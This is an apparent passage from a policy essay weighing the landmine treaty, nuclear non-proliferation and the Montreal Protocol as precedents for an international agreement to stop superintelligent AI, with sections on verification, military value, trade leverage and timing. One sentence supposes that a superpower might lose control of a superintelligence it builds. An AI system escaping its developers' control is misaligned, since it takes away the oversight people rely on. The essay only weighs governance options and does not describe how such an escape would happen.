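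The rule for when the protocol took effect shows the same problem. It required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. An equivalent rule for AI might require ratifying states to hold two thirds of the world's computing power. By Segal's figures for May 2025, all countries other than the United States together had only about 25 per cent, so such an agreement couldn't take effect without the United States. The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal avoids this only because its threshold counts GDP and population instead.

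Members of the Montreal Protocol also considered banning products that were made with ozone-depleting chemicals but no longer contained any, such as some electronics. They decided in 1993 that this wasn't practical. An AI coalition would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. It could stop importing American chatbots, but customs officers couldn't tell whether an American drug, car or piece of software had been designed with a banned model.

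### What made restraint possible

| Condition | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-damaging chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value to great powers | Modest | Very high | Very low | High, perhaps decisive |
| Ease of detecting violations | Good for use, poor for stockpiles | Good for large programmes | Fairly good | Good for large data centres, poor for the work inside them |
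| Great powers' interest in a limit | Weak | Strong for other countries, weak for themselves | Strong in the US | Little so far |
| Scope for shutting outsiders out of trade | Hardly relevant | Some, through controls on fuel and equipment | Large | Some, at great expense to members |

*Own assessments.*

Military value seems to best explain when these attempts succeeded. Great powers tolerated limits on mines because they had other ways to defend themselves, and smaller countries on Russia's border stopped accepting those limits when mines became useful to them. AI has more military value than mines, and people who argue for stopping superintelligence assume it could have more than nuclear weapons. If so, a superpower would probably give up superintelligence only if it expected to lose control of what it built.

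The more a state could gain by cheating on a treaty, the more verification matters. The landmine treaty has no standing inspectors and relies largely on members' own reports and on campaigners' research. That was tolerable because a few thousand hidden mines wouldn't let one member conquer another. Under the Montreal Protocol, atmospheric measurements revealed illegal production of an ozone-damaging gas in eastern China in the 2010s, and members had time to respond. If a hidden training run could produce a decisive lead, other states might not have time to respond, so an AI agreement would need much better inspection than either treaty. Large data centres are easy to find, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips were computing, and better algorithms would be easy to hide because they fit on a memory stick.

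Great-power interest can change quickly, as it did between Eisenhower and Kennedy, but Trump and Xi have not yet agreed to slow development. The trade condition is more promising for chip equipment than for AI services. Non-members would struggle to replace Dutch lithography machines, whereas members that refused American models would mostly deprive themselves. A country that gives up frontier AI may have no comparable substitute, while refrigerator makers soon had chemicals that cooled just as well.

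These comparisons are also weaker because private companies develop AI and sell it to hundreds of millions of people. Governments were almost the only lawful buyers of mines and warheads, so they could end most production by ceasing to order them. Private ownership isn't always an obstacle, though. DuPont found that it could profit from substitutes for CFCs, and an AI company that was confident of passing safety tests might welcome rules that its competitors would fail to meet.

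AI also has great civilian value that is hard to separate from its danger. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer members nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb. An AI treaty could similarly let people keep their current models, as MIRI's draft does, but much of the demand for stronger models comes from civilian customers.

Finally, AI changes faster than most treaties can be made or amended. The landmine ban took effect 29 months after Axworthy's invitation, which was unusually quick. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed almost ten years after Aiken's first proposal. A cap on training could also become outdated as methods improve. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial remedy. Its members can vote by a large majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change.

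### How encouraging the precedents are

An optimist can point out that small states often wrote the rules before great powers wanted them. Canada's coalition refused to weaken its landmine treaty for the United States, and most of the world's mine trade still disappeared. Aiken's outline for a nuclear nonproliferation treaty was ready when a more sympathetic US president took office. New Zealand defied its protector without ruining its economy, and the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to grow from a limited agreement into a universal one. On this view, middle powers should draft an AI agreement now, agree on inspections and trade measures, and be ready if an accident or a new government changes minds in Washington or Beijing.

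A sceptic would answer that none of these cases shows states without a valuable military technology making its owners stop building it. The great powers ignored the nuclear ban, used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to restrain others, and accepted trade measures that one of them had helped to design. Even the landmine ban, the best result for a coalition of smaller states, lost members once a real threat appeared. AI would be harder to restrict than landmines in nearly every respect.

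The sceptic has the stronger argument about coercion. The few earlier cases give a middle power no successful example to copy, though they can't prove that coercion is impossible, especially since no earlier coalition controlled anything as hard to replace as ASML's machines. The optimist makes a better case for preparation, which takes few resources and has worked before, but requires patience. Aiken waited more than two years for a change of president, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.
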